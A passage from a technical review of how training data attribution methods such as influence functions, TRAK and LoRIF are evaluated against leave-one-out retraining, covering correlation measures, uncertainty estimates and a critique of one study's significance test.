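| 0.40 | -0.31 to 0.82 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.32 to 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

Ten removals are barely enough to distinguish an excellent method from a mediocre one. Fifty are enough to distinguish a good method from a useless one, but not a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.50. The intervals assume randomly chosen removals and roughly Gaussian values. They are somewhat too narrow for Spearman correlation, and can be much too narrow for Pearson if a few effects are very large. They also don't account for attenuation.

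The sample size that matters is the number of removals, not the number of pairs. Fifty removals and 487 queries make 24,350 pairs, but each retrained model supplies 487 of them, so one unusual removal can affect the results for all queries.

### The leave-one-out test in LoRIF

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses an experimental design worth copying. LoRIF is an influence-function method that stores compressed gradients so that it can search large training sets quickly. Its main competitor, LoGRA, stores random projections of the gradients without compressing them further. The paper mostly evaluates the two by other means, but an appendix compares them with leave-one-out retraining as follows.

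1. Fix a training set of 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103 and take all 487 validation sequences as queries.
2. Choose 50 training sequences at random, before computing any attribution scores.
3. For each of 50 seeds, fine-tune GPT-2 small once on all the data and once without each chosen sequence. This takes $50 \times 51 = 2{,}550$ runs.
4. Within a seed, use the same initial weights and batches throughout. Removing a sequence shrinks its batch from eight to seven, so no later batch changes.
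5. Average the effects over the 50 seeds, and average each method's scores over the 50 models trained on all the data.
6. Compute the Spearman correlation over the 50 removals for each query, then average over the queries.

| Method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

This design avoids several of the problems above because neither method was used to choose the removals, both are tested on the same ones, and differences in scale between queries don't matter.

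Li and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap over queries. They drew 487 queries with replacement from the original 487, recalculated the mean, and repeated this 10,000 times. The intervals show how much the mean might change with other queries, but not with other removals or seeds, because every bootstrap sample uses the same 50 of each.

The published 95% interval could leave out the larger part of the uncertainty. With 50 removals, a correlation near 0.40 for a single query has a standard error of about 0.12. If these errors were independent between queries, averaging over 487 queries would make them negligible. If their correlation between queries were only 0.1, the standard error of the mean would be $0.12\sqrt{0.1 + 0.9/487} = 0.038$. The 95% interval would then extend about 0.075 on either side, making it six times as wide as the published one. The comparison between the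 two methods is more reliable than either figure alone, because an unusual set of removals would probably affect both. Still, the lead of 0.032 is established only for these 50 removals and 50 seeds.

A jackknife over removals would measure the missing part without any new training. The user splits the 50 removals at random into $G = 10$ groups of five and recalculates the difference between the two methods' mean correlations with each group left out in turn. If $d_g$ is the difference without group $g$ and $\bar d$ the mean of these ten values, the standard error is

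$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(d_g - \bar d)^2}.$$

Vary and colleagues use this method with 20 groups of training subsets to check one of their corrections. A bootstrap over removals is also possible, but drawing the same removal twice creates ties, which complicate Spearman correlation. The same calculation with groups of seeds shows how much the result depends on the seeds.

Correlations can vary widely between seeds. *RL-IF* (2026) tests attribution for reinforcement learning on FrozenLake, a small grid game, and reports leave-one-out Pearson correlations as means over seeds. Its own method reaches 0.687 with a standard error of 0.041, and TracIn reaches 0.538 with a standard error of 0.165. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.149 has a standard error of 0.170, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

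Anyone copying the LoRIF test could improve it further by also reporting Pearson correlation and by using different seeds for the models that supply the scores and the retrained models. LoRIF uses the same seeds for both.

The third is to add removals of the top-ranked sequences. For a given query, the random sample of 50 from 1,024 sequences has about a 61% chance of containing none of the ten most influential ones. The test therefore mostly measures how well a method orders ordinary examples.

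Li and colleagues test the top of the ranking in a separate experiment on the full dataset of 232,585 sequences. For each of ten queries, they removed the sequences that each method ranked highest, retrained with three seeds, and compared the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the query. Removing 25% of the data raised perplexity by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGRA's, and the bootstrap interval for the difference just excludes zero. Removing 128 sequences raised it by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGRA's, which is too close to separate the methods. Letting each method choose its own removals is fair here because the experiment compares rises in perplexity, not correlations within the chosen sets.

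### The dispute over fragility

Basu and colleagues called influence functions fragile because the correlations fell as networks became larger. For ground truth, they removed each example and continued training from the final model. On Iris, they used the query with the highest loss and the top 16.6% of the training examples, which is at most 25. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50. With 25 removals, a difference of this size between two independent samples isn't significant at the 5% level. Training without weight decay had a much clearer effect, lowering the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

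For larger networks, they removed the 40 most influential training images for each of two queries. The table shows their results on MNIST with weight decay.

| Network | Pearson, highest-loss query | Spearman, highest-loss query | Pearson, median-loss query | Spearman, median-loss query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
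| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Forty removals are too few to distinguish the four deepest networks, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.24 runs from -0.08 to 0.51. The data therefore don't establish the consistent decrease with depth that Basu and colleagues describe, but they do support a gap between the small CNN and those four networks. The correlation also depends on the query. LeNet's Pearson correlation is 0.83 for one query and 0.28 for the other, a larger difference than sampling error would explain.

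Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the disagreement with Basu and colleagues to the lack of repetition in the earlier work, and they also criticise Spearman correlation and retraining from the final parameters. They don't blame the choice of examples, although on Iris they chose differently from Basu and colleagues, removing the 40 training examples with the highest loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they removed the 40 examples with the largest absolute influence, close to what Basu and colleagues had done, and they too found that the correlation fell sharply in larger networks.

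The two papers disagree where they selected different examples and agree where they selected similar ones, so the selection is a plausible cause of the disagreement. But on Iris, Epifano and colleagues also retrained only the top layer and used only its gradients, which could explain that result just as well. With the other layers fixed, training the top layer of a classifier is normally a convex problem, and influence functions work well on such problems however deep the network is.

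The Iris dataset is small enough that one could remove every training example in turn, over several seeds, and compare the correlation across all examples with the correlations for the 25 most influential and the 40 with the highest loss. Neither paper used a random sample, so neither shows how well influence functions rank typical training examples.

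## Why Pearson and Spearman correlation disagree, and what both leave out

The Pearson correlation depends on how far each effect lies from the average, while the Spearman correlation depends only on each effect's rank. When a few removals have much larger effects than the rest, the two correlations can support opposite conclusions about the same estimates. Neither correlation changes if every estimate is ten times too small.

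### High Pearson, low Spearman

Suppose five removals have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, and a method estimates them as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 50. Both lists have a mean of 12. The products of the deviations sum to 1,800, and the squared deviations sum to 1,810 for each list, so the Pearson correlation is $1800/1810 = 0.99$. The squared rank differences are 9, 1, 1, 9 and 0, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{5 \times 24} = 0$.

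Pearson and Spearman differ here because the one large effect accounts for much more of the variation before ranking than after. The gap between the 50 and the other four accounts for 1,805 of the 1,810, and the differences among the four account for the other 5. The estimates reproduce the gap but reverse the differences, so the Pearson correlation is $(1805 - 5)/1810 \approx 0.994$. After ranking, the gap and the differences each account for 5 of a total of 10, so they cancel and the Spearman correlation is 0. Without the large effect, both correlations would be -1.

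### High Spearman, lower Pearson

If the estimates were instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their order would be perfect, so the Spearman correlation would be 1. The Pearson correlation would be $100/\sqrt{1810 \times 10} = 0.74$, because the method would badly underestimate the largest effect.

One extreme estimate can distort the Pearson correlation even more. If the estimates for $m$ removals are all perfect except one that grows without limit, as can happen when an influence function uses too little damping, the Pearson correlation approaches $z\sqrt{m}/(m-1)$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which that removal's true effect exceeds the mean. With $m = 50$ and $z = 1$, the Pearson correlation falls to 0.14, while the Spearman correlation stays at about 0.997 because the removal only moves from roughly 42nd place to 50th.

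A curved relation between estimates and effects also makes Pearson and Spearman correlation disagree, even without an outlier. Influence functions produce this curve because they treat the query's loss as linear in the parameters. This is why the five-number example had a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of 0.89. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same curvature in logistic regression and suggests a partial remedy, which is to estimate the new parameters with the influence function and then compute the loss at those parameters. In the five-number example, this raises the Pearson correlation to 0.99 and changes the estimate for removing the 10 from -1.2 to -0.48, much closer to the true effect of -0.375.

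A scatter plot shows which of these problems is present. If the points follow a smooth curve, computing the loss directly may help. A single stray point suggests a numerical fault.

### How uneven the effects of single removals are

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) simulated a classifier with three classes and 200 parameters. They removed 100 training examples one at a time and measured how much the model's output changed on ten new inputs unrelated to the training data, which gave 1,000 pairs of a removed example and a new input. They also measured the change on each removed example itself. The table gives the absolute size of these effects.

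| Query | 5% of effects are below | 95% of effects are below |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the removed example | 0.0007 | 0.067 |
| Identical to the removed example | 0.11 | 0.61 |

For unrelated queries, the second figure is about 93 times the first. The ratio would be about 31 if the effects were Gaussian and centred on zero, so they are more uneven than a Gaussian, though pooling ten queries with different scales may explain part of that. The effect on an identical query is far larger. Between these extremes, Tong and colleagues find that the effect grows roughly in proportion to the correlation between the two inputs, once that correlation is strong enough. A query that closely resembles a few training examples will therefore have a few large effects among many small ones.

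As a rough calculation, suppose a random sample of 50 removals contains one exact copy of the query, with an effect of 0.3, and 49 unrelated examples whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.034, which matches the table if those effects are Gaussian. The copy accounts for about 61% of the variation in effects. A method that estimates the copy's effect correctly and assigns the other 49 effects at random would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.6 and an expected Spearman correlation of $3/51 = 0.06$. If the copy instead had the smallest or largest effect in the table's second row, the Pearson correlation would be about 0.17 or 0.87.

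For single removals, a high Pearson correlation may depend on one or two examples, while the Spearman correlation mostly measures the order of the unimportant ones. Pearson better suits someone searching for the sources of an answer, who cares more about the copy than about the other 49 examples, but it is unstable because its value depends on whether the sample includes the copy. It is worth reporting both coefficients and recalculating Pearson without the removal that has the largest true effect, which would change it from 0.99 to -1 in the example with 50 removals.

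These figures come from a simulation with a small model and no seed noise, so the distribution in a neural network may have a different shape.

### Why the two nearly coincide in the linear datamodeling score

In the linear datamodeling score, each prediction is a sum over thousands of examples, so no single example matters much. Suppose one of 50,000 training examples has an effect ten times the standard deviation of the others. It would account for about two thirds of the variation in a sample of 50 single removals that included it, but for only about 0.2% of the variation across random halves of the data. By the central limit theorem, the sums are then close to Gaussian. If the retrained outputs are too, and the two are jointly Gaussian, the Pearson correlation $r$ determines the Spearman correlation:

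$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}.$$

The formula follows from the definition of Spearman correlation over all possible subsets.

1. For a random subset with output $a$ and prediction $b$, the definition is $\rho = 12\,\mathbb{E}[F_a(a)F_b(b)] - 3$. Here $F_a(a)$ is the share of subsets with an output below $a$, and $F_b(b)$ the share with a prediction below $b$.
2. Draw a second subset with output $a'$ and a third with prediction $b''$. The expectation is the probability that $a - a'$ and $b - b''$ are both positive.
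3. The two differences have only the first subset in common. With outputs and predictions scaled to a variance of 1, their covariance is $r$ and each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is $r/2$.
4. Two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation $c$ are both positive with probability $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin c}{2\pi}$. Setting $c = r/2$ and substituting gives the formula.

A Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48, and 0.90 corresponds to 0.89. The gap is largest near $r = 0.59$, where it is 0.018.

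Vary and colleagues compared Pearson and Spearman correlation in 220 settings with different datasets, attribution methods and numbers of seeds and attribution models. The two coefficients differed by up to about 0.02, close to the maximum possible under the formula. After accounting for the limited number of subsets, the Gaussian prediction was off by less than 0.006. These figures are averages over queries, so individual queries may deviate more.

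The agreement holds even though the values are not exactly Gaussian. When Vary and colleagues averaged over more seeds, the excess of extreme outputs shrank on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it came from training noise. It grew on WikiText-2, so the averaged outputs themselves seem to depart from a Gaussian there. Still, the conversion added an error of at most 0.004 in their separate check.

Published Pearson and Spearman scores can therefore be compared after conversion. The formula isn't suitable for converting correlations for single removals, but it can show when the effects are uneven. For LeNet, Bae and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.93 between influence estimates and the PBRF. If the values were Gaussian, the Spearman correlation would be 0.92, but they measured 0.52. A few large effects that the estimates captured would explain the difference, although the two coefficients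 alone can't confirm this.

### What TRAK's approximations preserve

Approximations can distort the estimated effects but preserve their order, and Spearman correlation would then be the fairer test. Tong and colleagues examined whether TRAK's approximations preserve the order by bounding the error of each of its main steps. They define an example's true influence as the change in the model's output when the model is retrained to minimum loss without that example. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of parameters, $k$ the number of dimensions after random projection, and $\|\beta^*\|$ the length of the vector of true parameters. They prove the following, up to constants and slowly growing factors.

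- **True influence.** It is of order $\|\beta^*\|^2/n$ when the query is identical to the training example, and at most of order $\|\beta^*\|/n$ when the two are unrelated.
- **Linearisation.** Treating the model's output as linear in its parameters can cause an error as large as the influence itself, in both cases.
- **Leave-one-out formula.** Its error is smaller than the influence by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so it hardly matters.
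- **Projection.** It multiplies the score by about $k/d$ for an identical query, but only by about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for an unrelated one.

An example's score on itself is roughly proportional to its leverage, which measures how much the fit at that example depends on the example itself. The leverages of all examples add up to the number of dimensions, so reducing $d$ dimensions to $k$ multiplies the average leverage by $k/d$. The score between unrelated examples is a sum of terms with random signs, which grows only with the square root of the number of terms, so it shrinks more slowly, by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$.

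Scores for identical queries are therefore about $\|\beta^*\|\sqrt{k/d}$ times as large as scores for unrelated ones, so $k$ must be much larger than $d/\|\beta^*\|^2$ to keep the two groups apart. In the simulation above, $\|\beta^*\| = 10$. The table compares this predicted ratio, with all constants set to 1, to the ratio of the 95% quantiles. The last column divides the 5% quantile for identical queries by the 95% quantile for unrelated ones, so a value below 1 means that the two groups overlap.

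| Score | Predicted ratio | Ratio of 95% quantiles | Low identical / high unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 10 | 9.1 | 1.66 |
| TRAK without projection | 10 | 9.0 | 1.49 |
| $k = 0.75d$ | 8.7 | 7.9 | 1.42 |
| $k = 0.5d$ | 7.1 | 6.6 | 1.11 |
| $k = 0.25d$ | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.89 |
| $k = 0.1d$ | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.42 |

The prediction works well for the typical ratio, but the condition on $k$ is much less useful as a practical limit. Here it only requires $k$ to be much larger than 2, yet the groups already overlap at $k = 50$ because effects vary widely within each group.

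TRAK separates large effects from small ones if the projection is not too severe, but it does not preserve their exact order. Tong and colleagues also tested this on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier of 1,800 parameters. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by true influence and by the approximations.

| Score | Same top image | Overlap of top 10 | Overlap of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
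| Linearisation only | 74% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 75% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TRAK, $k = 1350$ | 68% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| TRAK, $k = 900$ | 44% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| TRAK, $k = 450$ | 26% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Random order | 1% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With $k = 450$, the method finds the top image far more often than chance, but it separates the upper half of the images from the lower half little better than chance. None of the scores reproduced the exact order of the top ten for any test image.

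The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most neural networks. If the same condition applied to the GPT-2 experiment of Vary and colleagues, with 124 million parameters and 2,048 dimensions after projection, $\|\beta^*\|^2$ would have to be far above 60,000. Averaging the scores of $M$ independent models helps, because the condition then applies to $Mk$ instead of $k$. But TRAK averages two factors of the score separately and multiplies the averages, which leaves an error in the size of the scores that adding more models doesn't remove.

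An error as large as the true influence doesn't necessarily lower the correlation much. In the simulation, three of the four quantiles of the linearised scores were 1.6 to 1.8 times those of the true influence, and the fourth, for the smallest effects, was 2.7 times as large. Much of the error may therefore come from scores being too large by a common factor, which doesn't change either coefficient.

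### Right order, wrong size

Neither correlation changes when every estimate is multiplied by the same positive factor or shifted by the same amount. The factor matters when someone wants to know how much the loss would change, for example to decide how much to pay for a dataset. The shift matters because it can reverse signs. If the true effects are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2 and the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, but the two harmful examples appear helpful.

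Koh and colleagues found that influence estimates got the size of effects wrong when groups of examples were removed. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and, for most of them, built about 1,700 groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Some groups contained similar examples, some were random, and others contained examples with high or low influence on a chosen test point. They estimated a group's effect on a test point by summing its members' influences.

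Across all datasets and three measures of the effect, the estimates had a Spearman correlation with retraining between 0.89 and 0.99, but they mostly understated the effects, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A convex loss lies above its linear approximation, so the approximation understates a rise in loss and overstates a fall.

An influence function can rank groups of examples correctly but get the size of their effects wrong, even when the model is just an average. Removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples moves the average $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as far as the influence function predicts, which is 1.33 times as far for a quarter of the data. This factor is the same for every group of that size, so it lowers neither the Pearson nor the Spearman correlation.

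In logistic regression, the factor can differ between groups of the same size. Koh and colleagues derive it for groups of identical examples, using a Newton step. This replaces the loss on the remaining data with a quadratic curve and moves straight to its minimum, so unlike the influence function, it accounts for the change in the Hessian. If each of $m$ copies has leverage $h$, the effect on the prediction is

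$$\text{Newton estimate} = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1 - mh}.$$

With $h = 0.02$, the factor is 1.25 for removing 10 copies and 5 for removing 40. With $h = 0.001$, it is only 1.04 for removing 40. The influence function works worst when few remaining examples resemble the ones removed. Koh and colleagues used this to construct one dataset on which the estimates correlate poorly with the Newton step and another on which some estimates have the wrong sign. They could not explain why the correlations on real data were so much better than their theory requires.

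The choice of groups probably explains part of the high correlation. Larger groups tend to have larger effects, and about 1,200 of the 1,700 groups came from the two ends of the influence ranking, which widens the range of the estimates and raises the correlation. Koh and colleagues varied the average influence of small groups to limit the effect of size. Their second set of experiments avoids selection by influence. On a task about chemicals and diseases, each group contained the examples labelled by one of 28 rules. The Spearman correlation was 1, but the rules that labelled more examples also had more influence. On MultiNLI, a language task, each group contained the examples written by one of 380 crowdworkers. Group size did not predict influence, and the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86. The MultiNLI result is more informative because a method could not have achieved it just by counting examples.

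### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the size of each estimate by taking a separate Newton step for every training example. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of example $j$, $H$ the Hessian of the summed loss, and $H_{-j}$ the same Hessian without example $j$. The influence function estimates the change in the parameters from removing example $j$ as $H^{-1}g_j$, and the rescaled version estimates it as $H_{-j}^{-1}g_j$.

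For logistic regression, this needs no additional matrix inversion. An example with features $x_j$ and predicted probability $p_j$ contributes $p_j(1-p_j)\,x_jx_j^\top$ to the Hessian. Its gradient is a multiple of $x_j$, and the Sherman-Morrison formula for inverting a matrix after such a change gives

$$H_{-j}^{-1}g_j = \frac{H^{-1}g_j}{1 - h_j}, \qquad h_j = p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j^\top H^{-1}x_j.$$

The average leverage is at most $d/n$. For a dataset of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, this limit is 0.013, so the correction is tiny for an average example. For a spam dataset with 4,137 emails and 3,294 features, the limit is 0.80, which would make the correction a factor of about 5. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, lowers the leverage.

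Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from five logistic regression tasks on images, text and sound. In their plots, the rescaled estimates lie close to the line of perfect prediction, while the ordinary influence function estimates are usually too small. The difference disappeared when there were many more examples than features or when regularisation was strong. They also added a mislabelled copy of a test image to a training set and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. The ordinary influence function again underestimated the change.

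Rescaling can change the correlation as well as the size of the estimates. Suppose one example has an influence of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.05, and another has an influence of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5. The rescaled values are 1.05 and 1.6, so the order reverses. If all examples have the same leverage, the correlation stays the same and only the size improves. In the five-number model, every leverage is $1/5$, and rescaling gives the exact change in the mean.

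TRAK's leave-one-out formula contains the same denominator, but Park and colleagues dropped it because it made little difference to performance. They measured performance with the linear datamodeling score, which would not change if a common factor were removed.

The rescaled estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, so it misses interactions between the removed examples. For the 40 copies, each with a leverage of 0.02, the correct factor is 5, but rescaling gives $1/0.98 = 1.02$. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled estimate is close to a full Newton step if the group is not too large and different examples affect the Hessian in nearly unrelated directions. Copies violate the second condition, so the method suits single removals and groups of dissimilar examples, but not the clusters for which influence functions fail most badly.

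### Slope, squared error and overlap

Three more figures cover most of what the correlations leave out. The true effects in the table are again 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50.

| Estimates | Pearson | Spearman | Slope | Root mean squared error | Overlap of top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 50 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1 of 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.74 | 1 | 10 | 20.1 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20.2 | 2 of 2 |
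| 11, 12, 13, 14, 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 2 of 2 |

The slope of the straight line that best predicts the true effects $a$ from the estimates $b$ is the covariance of $a$ and $b$ divided by the variance of $b$. A slope of 2 means that differences between effects are typically twice as large as estimated. The intercept should be reported with the slope because it shows any constant offset. Independent seed noise in the retraining results lowers the correlation but doesn't bias the slope, because the slope's formula doesn't include the variance of those results. Noise in the attribution scores $b$ biases the slope towards zero.

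A slope of 1 is a meaningful target only for methods that estimate the change in loss, with the factor $1/n$ included. Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and TracIn scores are in other units, but one can fit the line on some removals and use it to convert the scores for other removals into predicted changes in loss.

**Squared error.** The mean squared difference between effects and estimates combines every kind of error:

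$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 = (\bar a - \bar b)^2 + (s_a - s_b)^2 + 2s_as_b(1 - r),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations with divisor $m$. The terms on the right come from the offset, the difference in spread and the imperfect correlation. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1, the estimates one of 0.5, the means agree and $r = 0.95$, the error is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. Five sixths of it comes from the difference in spread, which a single multiplication could fix. The error also needs a baseline. Estimating every effect as the mean effect would give an error of 1 here, so a method with a larger error predicts sizes worse than a constant does. Seed noise adds its own variance to the error, which the user can estimate and subtract.

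The **top-$k$ overlap** is the share of the $k$ largest true effects that are also among the $k$ largest estimates. It shows whether someone who inspects only the top of a ranking will see the right examples, which neither coefficient measures directly. It ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything below. Random guessing among $m$ examples gives an overlap of $k/m$ on average, so an overlap of 0.59 is weak for the top 50 of 100 but excellent for the top 5 of 100. Noise lowers the overlap too. With enough seeds, splitting them in half and comparing the top $k$ from each half shows how reproducible the true list is.

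## A worked case: eighteen experiments with leave-one-out retraining

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) ran eighteen small experiments in *A Bayesian Perspective On Training Data Attribution*. In each, they removed each training image in turn and retrained with several seeds. No low-compute attribution method's average scores tracked the average effects of removing the images. They presented the study at NeurIPS as *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*.

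The design is worth learning from because it measures the noise in the ground truth as well as the correlations. But the significance test contains an error, and some of the paper's labels contradict each other. The networks were also small even for 2023, so the figures don't carry over to today's large language models.

### The design

Nguyen and colleagues treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The leave-one-out effect of a training image on a query therefore has a mean and a spread, as does every estimate of it that takes less compute than retraining.

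Each of the eighteen experiments used either handwritten digits from three classes of MNIST or photographs from CIFAR-10. Training sets had 30 to 180 digits or 100 to 600 photographs, with 900 digits or 500 photographs as queries. Most of the networks were convolutional, with two or three convolutional layers. The rest were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They were pretrained, and the experiments trained only small added matrices (a method called LoRA) with 597,514 parameters in total.

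Each experiment followed the same steps.

1. Train ten models on the full training set. In most experiments, each model has its own initial weights. In the others, all ten start from the same weights and only the batch order differs.
2. For each training image, train ten more models with that image's loss set to zero, so the batches stay the same.
3. Save a checkpoint after each of the last five epochs. This gives 50 models with the image and 50 without it.
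4. For each query, take all 2,500 differences in loss between a model without the image and a model with it. Record their mean and standard deviation.
5. Compute four measures with each of the 50 full-data models: the effect of one additional training step on the image, the influence function, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos. Record their means and standard deviations too.
6. Compute a p-value for each pair of a training image and a query, for retraining and for each measure.
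7. Compute Pearson and Spearman correlations over all pairs, separately for the means, the standard deviations and the p-values.

With 150 training images, this takes $10 \times 151 = 1{,}510$ training runs. The eighteen experiments together work out to about 47,000 runs, which Nguyen and colleagues did on a single graphics card. That is only possible with very small networks and training sets.

Averaging Grad-Dot over checkpoints makes it a form of TracIn. This version covers only the last five epochs, out of 15 for digits and 30 for photographs, so it does not test TracIn over a whole training run.

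### How noisy the effects were

The p-value is the probability of an average effect at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the true average were zero. Nguyen and colleagues average the p-value over all pairs and take a high average as a sign that noise dominates. The table lists these averages but leaves out Grad-Dot because its average was within 0.015 of the influence function's in every row.

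| Network | Data | Training images | What varies | Leave-one-out | One step | Influence function | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | Digits | 30 | Initial weights | 0.058 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Two-layer | Digits | 60 | Initial weights | 0.421 | 0.148 | 0.251 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer | Digits | 90 | Initial weights | 0.714 | 0.355 | 0.466 | 0.209 |
| Two-layer | Digits | 120 | Initial weights | 0.675 | 0.346 | 0.469 | 0.218 |
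| Two-layer | Digits | 150 | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer | Digits | 180 | Initial weights | 0.374 | 0.254 | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer | Photographs | 100 | Initial weights | 0.665 | 0.424 | 0.607 | 0.352 |
| Two-layer | Photographs | 200 | Initial weights | 0.552 | 0.397 | 0.450 | 0.399 |
| Two-layer | Photographs | 300 | Initial weights | 0.543 | 0.389 | 0.456 | 0.313 |
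| Two-layer | Photographs | 400 | Initial weights | 0.619 | 0.418 | 0.562 | 0.344 |
| Two-layer | Photographs | 500 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.438 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| Two-layer | Photographs | 600 | Initial weights | 0.665 | 0.447 | 0.575 | 0.358 |
| Two-layer | Digits | 150 | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer | Photographs | 500 | Batch order | 0.623 | 0.374 | 0.535 | 0.314 |
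| Three-layer | Digits | 150 | Initial weights | 0.370 | 0.368 | 0.464 | 0.005 |
| Three-layer | Photographs | 500 | Initial weights | 0.687 | 0.432 | 0.579 | 0.365 |
| Transformer | Digits | 150 | Batch order | 0.786 | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.093 |
| Transformer | Photographs | 500 | Batch order | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.522 |

**Initial weights and batch order.** With 150 digits, the leave-one-out average falls from 0.331 to 0.025 when all runs start from the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that initial weights are the larger source of noise. The results on photographs support this less clearly. The paper's first table gives 0.487 for the batch-order experiment, but the full list gives 0.623 under the same label. Another table also gives 0.623, but its caption doesn't mention the additional checkpoints, so the higher figure may come from ten models on each side instead of 50.

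Nguyen and colleagues report that noise increases with model complexity. To show the effect of adding a third layer on digits, they compare 0.025 with 0.370, but the first figure comes from varying the batch order and the second, according to the full list, from varying the initial weights. When the initial weights vary in both cases, adding the third layer raises the average only from 0.331 to 0.370 on digits and lowers it slightly on photographs, from 0.692 to 0.687.

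The transformer's averages are much higher than those of the two-layer network on digits, and somewhat higher on photographs. Complexity may be one reason, but the transformer also started from a pretrained model. It classified 89% of the test photographs correctly, compared with less than 40% for the convolutional networks. If most of its ability came from pretraining, removing one of 500 photographs may have had very little effect.

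On digits, the average p-value rises as the training set grows to 90 images, then falls. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger training sets allow more varied batches, which adds noise, until the effects become so small that their variance falls too. But a p-value depends on the size of an effect relative to its noise, so shrinking both would not lower it. The photographs don't show the same pattern. Another experiment used all 60,000 MNIST digits and gave 0.761 on a sample of 1,000 pairs.

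The smallest experiment has 30 images, which fit into a single batch of 32. Unlike in the other experiments, every step therefore uses the whole training set, and the batches can't vary. Training lasts 15 steps, compared with 90 for 180 images.

In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled a random tenth of the training images and ranked every image by its estimated influence on itself, a common way to find labelling errors. The share of mislabelled images near the top of the ranking varied widely among the 50 models. Because of this noise, a user with only one model could get a much better or worse result than the average suggests.

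### The error in the significance test

The test compares the average effect with its standard error, which is how much that average would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Let $a_1, \dots, a_T$ be the query's losses under the $T$ models trained without an image, and $b_1, \dots, b_T$ its losses under the $T$ models trained with it. The variance of all $T^2$ differences is $s_a^2 + s_b^2$, the sum of the variances of the two lists. If the models are independent, the standard errors are

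$$\text{correct: } \sqrt{\frac{s_a^2 + s_b^2}{T}}, \qquad \text{as printed: } \sqrt{\frac{s_a^2 + s_b^2}{T^2}}.$$

The printed version treats the 2,500 differences as independent observations, although they come from only 50 models on each side. Its standard error is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt{50} = 7.1$. The five checkpoints from each run also resemble each other. If they were identical, each side would have only ten independent models, and the factor would be $50/\sqrt{10} = 15.8$.

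Such a test finds significant effects in pure noise. If all true effects were zero, a correct test would give an average p-value of 0.5. With Gaussian noise and a standard error too small by a factor $k$, the average is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k,$$

which is 0.09 for $k = 7.1$ and 0.04 for $k = 15.8$. Nguyen and colleagues take the average of 0.025 in the batch-order experiment on digits to mean that almost every training image consistently influences every query. Under the printed formula, an average that low is only weak evidence of any effect.

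The formula would also make extra checkpoints look useful when they aren't. Nguyen and colleagues used all five checkpoints because they found that p-values fell as they added more. But five identical copies of each model would divide the printed standard error by five while leaving the variance unchanged.

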